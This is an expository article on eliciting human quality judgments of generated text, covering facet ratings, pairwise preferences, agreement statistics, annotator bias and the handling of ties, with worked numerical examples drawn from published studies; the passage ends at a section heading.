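# Eliciting human quality judgments for text generation: facet ratings, pairwise preferences and the choice of what to label

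## Human judgments of generated text and what they are used for

Human evaluation of generated text means asking people to judge the quality of text written by computer programs. Researchers use these judgments to find out which of several summarizers, translation programs or chatbots works best, and whether they can trust cheaper automatic measures of quality. People remain the reference point because no formula yet captures what makes a summary good. But their time costs money and they disagree with one another, and most of the method deals with these two problems.

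Suppose a news organisation wants to choose among ten summarizers and tests each one on 300 articles, producing 3,000 summaries. Having three annotators score every summary on four qualities would take 36,000 scores. Having one annotator compare every pair of summaries of the same article would take 13,500 comparisons, or 45 per article. The organisation can pay for perhaps 3,000 judgments of either kind, so it can't collect most of them.

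Research projects also need many human judgments. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings of 16 summarizers on 100 news articles for four qualities, which comes to 6,400 scores even with one rater per summary. According to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), judging even 100 summaries per summarizer can take weeks.

### The terms

A *system* is a model or program that produces text and that an evaluator wants to rank. An *item* is one input, such as an article, that every system responds to; some papers call it an instance or a datapoint. An *output* is the text that one system produces for one item. A *facet* is one named quality of an output, such as fluency or factual consistency.

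In a *facet rating*, an annotator gives one output a score or category on one facet. The score is often a point on a Likert scale, a short series of ordered steps such as 1 to 5. In a *pairwise preference*, the annotator says which of two outputs for the same item is better, sometimes with a tie allowed. The *annotation budget* is the number of judgments, or hours of annotators' time, that the evaluator can pay for.

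Two summaries from the data of Fabbri and colleagues show why it is useful to rate facets separately. Both describe a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One ends a sentence with "camera camera camera" but is faithful to the article, and experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The other reads well but says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. A pairwise preference between the two would depend on how much the annotator minds each fault. The choice of annotators also matters. Crowd workers gave the repetitive summary 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency, and the false one 3.4 for both, so on average they rated the false summary slightly higher for consistency.

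### Scoring one output and ranking systems

An evaluator may want to know whether a particular summary is good enough to publish, or may want a *system-level ranking*, which orders systems by combining judgments over many items. These goals place very different demands on annotators.

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, formally define the ranking task. Given a set of items X, a set of systems and a budget B, the task is to find a subset Y of X that costs no more than B to label. The human ranking of the systems on Y should be as close as possible to the *full-pool ranking*, which is the ranking that would result if people labelled every item in X. This definition does not require the scores of individual outputs to be correct. Evaluators usually pick Y at random.

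A hypothetical example shows how much averaging ratings helps. System A deserves half a point more than system B on a seven-point scale, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If an annotator rates one output from each system, A scores higher only about 59% of the time. Averaging n independent ratings divides the standard deviation of the error by the square root of n. With 100 ratings per system, it falls from 1.5 points to 0.15, and A scores higher about 99% of the time, even though the individual ratings are no more accurate.

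Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found this pattern in real ratings. They took 100 news articles, each with summaries from four summarizers and a human-written reference, and had 60 crowd workers rate coherence from 1 to 7, with three workers rating each summary. Agreement on individual summaries was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce). They then randomly split the judgments into two halves with no annotators or articles in common, computed each system's average in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. The mean correlation over 1,000 such splits was 0.96.

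That correlation is less reassuring than it looks, because the five averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, and a correlation over so wide a spread stays high even when similar averages swap ranks. The reference summaries (4.33) and one of the summarizers (4.17) remained statistically indistinguishable. Averaging established the broad order but not which of these two was better, a common situation when all the systems being evaluated are fairly good.

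Averaging also cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If every annotator favours long summaries, adding more annotators will not stop the long-winded system from being ranked too high. And if annotators share no understanding of a facet, averaging may not produce a meaningful score. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) shows averaging helping with one measure and failing with another. Three annotators marked errors in texts that systems had written from structured data. For the total number of errors, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.578 on single outputs to 0.902 on system totals. For errors of the type "misleading", it was 0.033 on single outputs and −0.072 on system totals. The labels were therefore reliable enough to rank the systems overall, but not to tell which one misled readers least.

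### Measuring agreement between annotators

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. Its fault is that guessing produces agreement too. Cohen's kappa subtracts the part that chance would supply:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators label 100 utterances as statements or requests for information and agree on 70. One annotator uses "statement" 30% of the time and the other 40%. If each labelled at random at those rates, both would choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of utterances and "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is therefore 54%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

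The correction for chance matters most when one answer dominates. If 95% of the utterances are statements, two annotators guessing at that rate will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. The same problem can easily arise with facets on which most outputs are faultless. In Steen and Markert's study, for example, most ratings of repetitiveness were the top score of 7.

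Kappa in its basic form treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha lets the evaluator say how far apart two answers are. It also copes with more than two annotators and with missing answers. Its form is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For example, two annotators might give the first of three summaries 1 and 2, the second 3 and 3, and the third 5 and 4. With squared difference as the distance, the disagreements are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the six ratings, whichever summaries they belong to, which is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. If the evaluator treats the scores as unordered labels, alpha falls to 0.29, because the annotators gave the same label to only one of the three summaries. Readers therefore need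 to know which distance was used to interpret a reported alpha.

Computational linguists have often treated 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value for an agreement coefficient. Under that rule, Steen and Markert's coherence ratings should have been discarded, even though they reproduced the broad order of the systems almost perfectly. The rule suits people who need each label to be right. But even high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

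### Measuring agreement between rankings

Evaluators mostly use Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho to compare two orderings of the same systems. Both coefficients equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose the full pool of items ranks four summarizers A, B, C, D and a subset ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six possible pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the distance each system moves between the rankings. For n systems without ties, it is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n(n² − 1)). Here A and B each move one place, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Squaring gives long moves more weight. If D instead moves from last place to first and the others keep their order, tau is 0 and rho is −0.2.

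Tau is easier to interpret. Fabbri and colleagues found a tau of 0.25 between experts' coherence ratings and ROUGE-1, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. If there are no ties, this means that the ratings and ROUGE-1 rank about five of every eight pairs of systems in the same order, compared with four by chance.

Neither coefficient reflects how certain the order of the systems is. Swapping two adjacent systems that are practically equal lowers either coefficient as much as swapping two that clearly differ. Zouhar and colleagues therefore judge their subsets by soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for the statistical strength of each comparison.

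### What researchers do in practice

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human evaluation of long-form generation, meaning free text such as summaries, stories and dialogue but not translations or code. They read 284 papers in full from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Binary judgments were the most common format, used in 26% of papers, followed by pairwise comparison and Likert scales at 22% each and other numeric scales at 21%. A paper could use more than one format. Likert scales were more common in older work. In the summarization papers from 2017 to 2019 that Steen and Markert surveyed, 43 of 95 human studies used Likert scales and 14 used pairwise comparison.

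The studies are small. Among papers that gave the figures, the median was 170 annotated samples and three annotators, with sample counts ranging from 10 to 23,040. If each sample is a single output, a median-sized study comparing ten systems would cover 17 articles. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Only 46% reported agreement between annotators. About half included the annotators' guidelines or gave a reason for their choice of facets, and 9% reported a standard error, confidence interval or similar statistic.

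Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a thin mention of a detail, so practice is probably worse than these numbers. On binary questions, their annotators matched the lead authors' consensus only 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. That agreement is tolerable for estimating proportions over 284 papers but a weak basis for judging any one of them.

### Why human labels matter when models do the judging

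Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract evaluation details from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. Language models graded outputs in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Papers with a model judge were nonetheless 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, after adjustment for year, task and conference.

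This is partly because researchers also use human labels to check model judges. Mei and colleagues estimate that the share of papers in which people and models judged the same facets went from 4% at the EMNLP conference in 2023 to 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. They describe this use as rising. It was more common in 2025 than in 2023, but the rise was not steady.

Judges are used far more often than they are checked against people. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared a judge with people, about a third of the share that used one. In 70 papers that the team read by hand, judges' assessments of overall quality correlated moderately well with people's, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

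Some of that shortfall may come from noise in the human labels. A judge cannot correlate strongly with labels that are mostly noise, and single human ratings of coherence can be very noisy, as the alpha of 0.22 showed. Checking whether a judge grades individual outputs correctly is the more demanding goal, and it requires more reliable labels for each output than a ranking of systems would.

### The decisions in order

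The organisation that has ten summarizers and can collect 3,000 judgments has to answer the following questions, roughly in this order, because each answer narrows the options for the later ones.

1. Whether it needs trustworthy scores for single outputs or only a ranking of the systems.
2. Which facets matter to the people who will read the summaries, and how to define them for annotators.
3. Whether to ask for facet ratings, pairwise preferences or some of each.
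4. Who should judge, and how to combine the answers of annotators who care about different facets.
5. How many judgments to buy, and how to spread them over items and annotators.
6. Whether to draw the items at random or pick those most likely to separate the systems.
7. Whether to bring in automatic scores, from a metric or a model judge, and how to keep their errors out of the result.
8. If annotators compare outputs in pairs, which two systems to show them next, and when to stop.

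## Collecting ratings of separate qualities

### Choosing the facets

A facet is worth rating if a low score on it would change what the evaluator does. The organisation with ten summarizers expects many readers to read only the summary, so it cares more about false statements than about clumsy sentences. Fabbri and colleagues' four facets suit this organisation fairly well.

| Facet | What the annotator judges | Must the annotator read the article? | A typical fault |
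|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the summary has the important content and nothing else | Yes | It omits the main event or pads the story |
| Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement | Yes | It changes or invents a fact |
| Coherence | Whether the sentences build on one another | No | It reads as a heap of related facts |
| Fluency | Whether each sentence is well formed | No | It contains a fragment or a grammatical error |

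(Evaluators can also measure relevance by counting how many pieces of content from a prepared list appear in the summary.)

A facet stops being useful once every system does well on it. Steen and Markert left fluency out of their experiments because recent summarizers were too fluent for it to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues found that researchers who evaluate dialogue now rate fluency and informativeness much less often than they did in 2020. Different tasks also need different facets. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, researchers often rated coherence in stories and correctness in answers to questions. Only a quarter of those papers cited earlier work to justify their choice of facets.

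An evaluator can also derive the facets from ratings. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), crowd workers rated German summaries and machine translations on sliders labelled with pairs of adjectives. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which groups scales whose scores rise and fall together, and ended with four facets measured by eight adjective pairs for each type of text. This method avoids asking annotators for two scores they can't tell apart. But it can't show which facets matter to the organisation, and even a serious fault won't form a factor if it hardly varied in the sample.

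### Defining a facet so that two people apply it alike

The name of a facet is a poor guide to what annotators judged. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers on text generation that contained 478 evaluations of single qualities. The papers used 204 names for what the team judged to be 71 different qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, some of them combinations of several qualities, and "coherence" had eight. The papers gave no definition of the quality for more than half of the evaluations, and for 65% they did not report the question that annotators answered. These counts are rough, because nine members of the team, working separately, barely agreed on which quality a paper had measured (an alpha of 0.12). But *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found a similar problem in its own survey, where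 nearly half of the evaluations of "fluency" actually measured grammaticality or naturalness.

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that all report fluency. One defines it only as "judging the question fluency", another as grammatical and well-formed text, and the third as text that is both grammatical and logical. The sentence "The meeting ran from noon until eleven that morning" would score well under the second definition and badly under the third.

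As a remedy, Belz and colleagues drew 111 standard names and definitions from surveys of published evaluations. Each definition completes a sentence that begins "A better system...". Writing such a sentence is useful even for evaluators who don't use the taxonomy. To define consistency, the organisation might write, "A better system produces summaries with fewer statements that the article does not support." Annotators would otherwise have to decide for themselves how to treat a true fact that a summarizer has added from general knowledge. Under this definition, and under the one that Fabbri and colleagues used, it counts as a fault.

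*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how an experiment was run, specifies a facet through three questions about the type of quality (correctness, for example), the aspect of the output (its form, its content or both), and whether annotators judge the output on its own or against something else, such as the input. In *HEDS 3.0*, the current version of the form, Belz and Thomson (2025) ask for the name and definition shown to annotators, along with the matching standard name. They recommend filling in the form before the experiment starts, which stops researchers from redefining a facet after seeing the results.

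More detailed definitions seem to work better. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), researchers damaged texts in known ways and asked people to judge them under definitions of varying detail. With more detailed definitions, annotators agreed more with one another and more often marked down the qualities the researchers had meant to damage. The match with the intended damage was 94.4% under the most detailed definitions. However, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, warns that well-specified human evaluation costs more to run.

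Small wording changes can also move the boundary between facets. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) restates the four summary facets as instructions for a model judge, and its definition of coherence includes whether the sentences "sound natural". A rater could therefore lower the coherence score for one stilted sentence, which Fabbri and colleagues would have put under fluency. Repetition is even harder to place. A word repeated by accident lowers fluency, but Fabbri and colleagues told annotators to penalize redundancy, such as a fact stated twice, under relevance. The guidelines need a rule for such cases, or a separate facet for repetition, which Steen and Markert used.

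Each question should also ask about only one quality. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions that mixed two or more. If an annotator has to rate how "grammatical and readable" a text is, and the text is grammatical but hard to read, the score depends on which quality the annotator gives more weight.

### Choosing a scale, writing anchors and piloting

A *binary* question suits a facet on which one fault is enough to fail an output. If annotators are asked "Does the summary state anything that the article does not support?", the average answer is the share of faulty summaries. But a binary question treats a misspelt name and an invented death alike. *Labelled categories*, such as "no error", "minor error" and "major error", keep that distinction. A *Likert scale* has more steps and suits qualities that come in degrees, such as coherence. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of the field,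 reports that by about 2010 most researchers who ran human evaluations of generated text used either Likert scales or rankings. A *continuous slider*, often running from 0 to 100, lets annotators record smaller differences, but it has too many points to describe each one.

Descriptions of the points on a scale are called *anchors*. For consistency on a five-point scale, they might read as follows:

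- 5: the article supports every statement.
- 4: one detail is imprecise but not wrong.
- 3: one minor detail is wrong.
- 2: one main fact is wrong.
- 1: several main facts are wrong.

Evaluators often describe only the two ends of a rating scale, although annotators may need more help with the middle. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked raters to compare scientific texts by people with paraphrases by a language model, on scales with a neutral midpoint. The raters reported less confidence when they chose intermediate points. They also found every quality except clarity hard to judge because the questions were so subjective, and better descriptions of the points may not fix that.

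A pilot shows whether the definitions and anchors work. All annotators rate the same twenty or so outputs, some with known faults, and then explain the scores on which they differ. If two annotators read a definition differently, the evaluator rewrites it. If they read it the same way and still disagree, they may have different tastes, which rewriting won't change. The next pilot needs new outputs because annotators will agree on the ones they have already discussed.

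Howcroft and colleagues went through this cycle with their own guidelines for reading papers. Between two tests on different sets of papers, alpha for the type of rating scale rose from 0.08 to 0.39. Alpha for the quality being measured fell from 0.20 to 0.12, partly because the papers gave too little information for any guideline to help. Mei and colleagues found that only 22% of papers described any procedure for ensuring annotation quality, such as a pilot or a training period.

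A rise in agreement after raters see one another's scores may also not mean that the ratings improved. The three experts who worked for Fabbri and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.41 in their first round. They then saw one another's scores and re-examined those that differed by more than two points, and alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise must have come from correcting mistakes. But alpha would also have risen if an expert who disagreed with the other two had simply adopted their view, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

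### Lenient and strict annotators

Even with good anchors, some people give higher scores than others. A simple model of a rating is

score = quality of the output + leniency of the annotator + noise

Averaging reduces the noise, but it removes the effect of leniency on comparisons only if every system gets the same mix of annotators. Suppose a lenient annotator gives 4 and a strict one gives 2 to equally good outputs. If the lenient annotator rates 75% of system A's outputs and 25% of system B's, and the strict one rates the rest, A averages 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 and B averages 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. A appears one point better even though the systems are equally good, and collecting more ratings in the same proportions would not close the gap. If each annotator rates half of each system's outputs, both systems average 3.

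Steen and Markert achieved this balance by dividing their articles into 20 blocks of five. Each annotator rated all 25 summaries in one block, five from each source, so no source had more than its share of lenient annotators.

When the assignment is already unbalanced, evaluators often standardize the scores. From each score they subtract that annotator's average, then divide by that annotator's standard deviation:

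z = (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation

If a lenient annotator scores three summaries 3, 4 and 5, and a strict one scores the same summaries 1, 2 and 3, both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

Standardizing assumes that the annotators saw outputs of similar quality, and an unbalanced assignment can break that assumption. Suppose two annotators are equally lenient, A's outputs deserve 4 and B's deserve 3, and the first annotator again rates 75% of A's outputs and 25% of B's. The first annotator's average is 3.75 and the second's is 3.25. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between A and B from 1 point to 0.75, because it removes part of A's advantage as if it were the first annotator's leniency. If the first annotator had rated only A and the second only B, the gap would have vanished. A regression that estimates system and annotator effects together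 recovers the full point in the 75–25 case, but no method can separate quality from leniency if each annotator sees only one system, so it is safer to balance the assignment from the start.

### Halo effects, order effects and scores at the top of the scale

Annotators who dislike a summary for one fault may mark it down on every facet, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. The experts gave the false summary of the Buckingham Palace story very different scores on different facets, while the crowd workers' average scores on all four facets were between 3.2 and 4.0. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers' opinion of the whole summary influenced each score.

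Carelessness would produce much the same pattern as a halo effect, because random scores average out near the middle of the scale on every facet. The crowd's scores had almost no correlation with the experts', which fits carelessness at least as well. Individual scores can help separate the two explanations. Under a halo effect, a worker who scores a summary unusually low for fluency will tend to score it unusually low for consistency too, even after the evaluator adjusts for that worker's general strictness, whereas random scoring produces no such link.

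A correlation between facets doesn't prove a halo effect either. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of 200 short Persian literary texts, ratings of originality, creativity and attractiveness had pairwise correlations of 0.56 to 0.58. Original texts may be more attractive, or readers who like a text may give it higher scores on all three facets. *CLIN* cautions against inferring causes from these correlations. An evaluator can test for a halo effect directly by changing one fact in a fluent summary and giving the two versions to different annotators. Without a halo effect, the fluency score should stay the same.

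Having annotators rate one facet at a time, in separate sessions, makes it harder to carry an opinion from one score to the next, but they must read each summary up to four times. Filters can remove the worst cases with less effort. The German study excluded participants who finished in 240 seconds or less (40% of the expected time) or who set every slider for a sentence to the same value. The identical-values filter needs care when outputs are very good, because a faultless sentence may deserve the top score on every slider.

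The order of presentation can also affect ratings. A mediocre summary may look good after a terrible one, and tired annotators may read less closely. Fabbri and colleagues showed summaries in groups of five and shuffled both the groups and the order within them for each annotator. Shuffling spreads order effects evenly over the systems, so they add noise instead of favouring one system. Each group also included the article's reference summary as a common point of comparison, but it was an unreliable one because the references averaged only 3.26 for coherence and some were much worse than others.

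A different problem arises when nearly every output gets the top score. In the experts' ratings, most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, while their averages for coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. Even small differences near the top may matter. For consistency, the summarizer BART averaged 4.94 and one version of Pegasus, another summarizer, averaged 4.85. If every faulty summary had scored 2 and every other summary 5, these averages would mean that 2% of BART's summaries were faulty and 5% of Pegasus's. An editor would care about that difference, but with 100 articles it amounts to two faulty summaries against five, too few to tell the systems apart. A longer scale wouldn't help much. The evaluator needs more outputs or harder articles, and could just as well ask a binary question.

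### The equal-steps objection

Likert scores have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be worth the same as the step from 4 to 5. An average treats all steps as equal. Suppose an annotator finds summaries unusable if they score 1 or 2 and sees little difference between 3, 4 and 5, so the five scores are worth 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 to them. System A always gets 3, while system B gets 2 half the time and 5 the other half. B has the higher average score, 3.5 against 3, but A is worth more to the annotator, with an average value of 6 against 4.5.

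Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) make this objection in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers treated the steps on the rating scale as equal and only one justified doing so. Standardizing the scores doesn't help, because it shifts and stretches an annotator's whole scale without changing the relative size of the steps.

They also prove that averages can mislead even when the steps are equal, because Likert scores are rounded. Suppose annotators round up. Every output of system X deserves 3.0 and gets 3. Half of system Y's outputs deserve 2.1 and get 3, and the other half deserve 3.1 and get 4. X's outputs are better on average (3.0 versus 2.6), but Y gets the higher average score (3.5 versus 3).

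This kind of reversal is possible only when the true gap is smaller than one step, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that new systems often improve on old ones by very little. The two systems' outputs must also fall at different places within the steps. If the quality of each system's outputs varies smoothly over several steps, rounding up adds about half a step to both averages and the error cancels. A reversal is more likely when scores bunch together, as they do near the top of a scale.

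Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend using continuous scales and showing annotators an example of the best and worst possible outputs, so that they all share the same end points. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, has used a 0-to-100 scale since 2017. A continuous scale largely removes the rounding, but annotators may still treat the distance from 10 to 20 as larger than the distance from 80 to 90. The examples are also hard to supply for tasks like story writing, where an output can be excellent in many different ways.

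Evaluators can instead keep the Likert scale and change the analysis. Steen and Markert used an *ordered logit* model, which in outline is

log-odds that the score is c or lower = threshold for c − (system effect + annotator effect + article effect)

The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps between scores can have different widths. If the threshold for 3 is 0, a system with an effect of 0 has a 50% chance of scoring 3 or lower with a typical annotator and article, and a system with an effect of 1 has a 27% chance. The annotator effect also accounts for leniency. But all annotators share the same spacing between thresholds, so the model is a poor fit for someone who uses only 1s and 5s.

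A simpler check needs no model. For each point on the scale, the evaluator compares the share of each system's outputs that score at least that high. If one system leads at some points and trails at none, it has the higher average however unequal the steps are. In the example above, all of A's outputs score at least 3 and only half of B's do, but B leads at 4 and 5. Which system has the higher average therefore depends on the size of the steps, and the evaluator should report both sets of shares instead of declaring a winner.

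There is less evidence on how often averaging goes wrong in practice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked 90 crowd workers to judge stories by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3, and listed five results they expected, mainly that larger models would do better. Average Likert scores matched two of the five. Their own method, in which annotators read several outputs from each system and estimate the chance that one system is the better writer, matched all five.

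The Likert averages did put the four models in the expected order, however, although two of the three gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that a shortage of data can't explain this, because their tests had a power close to 1 at the observed differences, but tests with that much power would have found those differences significant. The other unexpected result was that the largest model scored higher than human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had expected a tie because annotators in an earlier study couldn't tell the two apart, but that doesn't mean readers like them equally. The experiment supports the claim that Likert averages were less sensitive more strongly than the claim that they put systems in the wrong order.

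### Diagnosis and thresholds

Facet ratings show what is wrong with a system. In the experts' ratings, the language model GPT-2, used without training on the task, averaged 3.63 for coherence and 3.40 for consistency. The summarizer Bottom-Up averaged 2.73 for coherence and 4.25 for consistency. GPT-2's developers should therefore work on its factual accuracy, and Bottom-Up's on how its sentences fit together. Neither an overall preference between the two systems nor a weighted total of the facets would show this difference.

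An evaluator could collect a separate preference for each facet, but a preference on consistency, for example, would show only which system is more consistent, and both might be unfit to publish. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their own method has a similar limit, since it estimates how likely one system is to be better, but not how much better it is. The organisation may find that the best of its ten summarizers is still not good enough, or that it beats the current one by too little to justify switching.

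To decide whether a system is good enough, the organisation might require that at least 95% of its summaries contain no unsupported statement. It must apply this rule to the original labels, because standardized scores show only how an output compares with the others that the same annotator saw. Balanced assignment spreads the effect of leniency evenly across systems, but lenient annotators could still pass all of them. To guard against this, the organisation can have each annotator label some summaries that experts have already checked.

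An average score is also a poor basis for such a rule. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a small amount of offensive text can make a public chatbot unusable, however good its other answers are. The evaluator should report how often faults this serious occur, along with the uncertainty. If annotators find none in 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

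## Collecting pairwise preferences and turning them into a ranking

A lenient annotator is lenient towards both outputs in a pair, so leniency has little effect on a pairwise preference, but the evaluator learns only which output the annotator preferred. Turning many preferences into a ranking requires a fair way to collect them and a rule for combining them.

### Wording the question

Annotators can state a preference overall or on one facet. The organisation choosing a summarizer might ask them, "Which summary would you rather see published with this article?" This matches the decision it has to make, but leaves each annotator to weigh accuracy against style. It could instead ask, "Which summary contains fewer statements that the article does not support?" This gives every annotator the same criterion but ignores everything else.

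An evaluator can also ask about both specific qualities and overall preference. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators compared answers to coding prompts on seven named qualities, such as clarity and tone, and then gave an overall preference. Asking about the qualities first may lead annotators to give them more weight in the overall preference, so an evaluator who wants an unprompted preference should ask for it first.

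Another option is to prioritise the criteria. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) told annotators to judge mainly on correctness and to use length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. This suits an organisation that would never trade accuracy for style, but it means that a trivial error outweighs any difference in readability.

Annotators can find it easier to say what they would do than to judge an abstract quality. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, asked two experts which of two conversations would make them more likely to talk to the chatbot again. The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, though both were researchers trained in the field.

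Small changes in wording may also matter. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, tested 13 questions on crowd workers, with about 20 workers per question. Every worker saw the same two conversations, one between two people and one between a person and a weak chatbot. When asked which speaker was "more boring to talk to", 69.6% of workers gave the same answer. Agreement was 86.7% when workers were asked which speaker they would call more interesting if they had to call one interesting and one boring. That gap amounts to three or four workers and could easily be due to chance, so the experiment supports piloting several wordings more than it supports adopting the second one.

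### Randomizing left and right

Annotators may favour the output they see first or the one they see last. If one system always appears on the left, any such bias will affect its win rate, so the evaluator should randomise the systems' positions for every comparison and record them.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Ratings of the same answers also favoured the second answer, but the order could have influenced those ratings too. Randomising the order of the answers in each pair would have ruled out the second explanation.

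Randomizing which system's output appears on the left turns a bias toward one side into noise, just as shuffling outputs does for ratings. Suppose annotators prefer system A in 70% of the comparisons they read, but click on the left without reading in a fifth of all comparisons. On average, half of those clicks go to each system, so A's win rate falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. A still leads, but the smaller gap takes more comparisons to detect.

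To measure the problem, the evaluator can repeat some pairs with the sides swapped. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calls the chance of getting the same verdict both times *order consistency*, and treats a low value as a sign of careless work. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, repeated 10% of its comparisons this way, and annotators kept their verdict more than 90% of the time. Annotators can also change their minds even when the order stays the same, so it helps to repeat a few pairs without swapping them.

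Li and colleagues checked their procedure by comparing a chatbot with itself, and the votes split about evenly, as they should. They also gave each worker a first comparison with an obvious answer and discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong.

### Ties and "neither"

When a form has a "tie" button, annotators have to decide how large a difference must be before it counts, and they set different thresholds. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people compare 120 pairs of answers written by language models. They excluded one annotator who agreed with the others less than the others agreed among themselves. The remaining five reached an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two of them, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner.

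When both annotators picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68, which corresponds to about 84% agreement if each side wins half the time. Part of that improvement comes from selection, since two people are more likely to pick a winner when the difference is obvious. But most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was worth reporting rather than which answer was better, so when Casu and colleagues scored model judges against these annotators, they gave half credit if one chose a tie and the other a winner, and no credit if they chose opposite winners.

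Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. Much of the indecision that ties would have recorded showed up as disagreement between annotators instead. For 22% of the pairs, the annotators' choices averaged roughly zero, and the researchers discarded those pairs before training models on the data.

A forced choice does little harm to a ranking if annotators guess evenly between outputs they can't tell apart, but more if they fall back on a cue such as length. It also hides how often two systems are interchangeable, which the organisation would want to know if one of them is cheaper.

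Two excellent summaries and two useless ones can both produce a tie, so the form needs a separate button for "neither is acceptable". *Learning When to Trust* combined this option with "cannot judge", which makes the count hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues offered "cannot tell" and discarded those pairs, which is reasonable when building a clean test set for an automatic measure. In a comparison of systems, though, it would remove evidence that the systems are close in quality.

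A tie is weak evidence that two systems are equally good. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models, 30–40% of votes are ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest prompts, and also on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found instead that ties were concentrated among evenly matched systems, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the size of the preference. These findings may both hold, because the prompt may matter most in a single vote, while averaging over many prompts makes a weak effect of closeness easier to see.

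The evaluator must also decide how to count ties. Suppose system A wins 30 of 100 comparisons, system B wins 20 and the other 50 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 60%. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, as in the *Command A* report (2025), gives 55%. The two rules always agree on which of two systems is ahead, but they can rank a larger group differently if some systems tie more often than others. Dropping ties also makes systems look easier to tell apart than they are.

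Tang and colleagues predicted Arena votes better when they ignored ties in updating the models' ratings, a relative improvement of 1–3%. That gain is too small to settle whether to ignore ties or count them. Counting each tie as half a win for both models and reporting the number of ties lets readers recalculate the result either way.

### Degrees of preference and reasons

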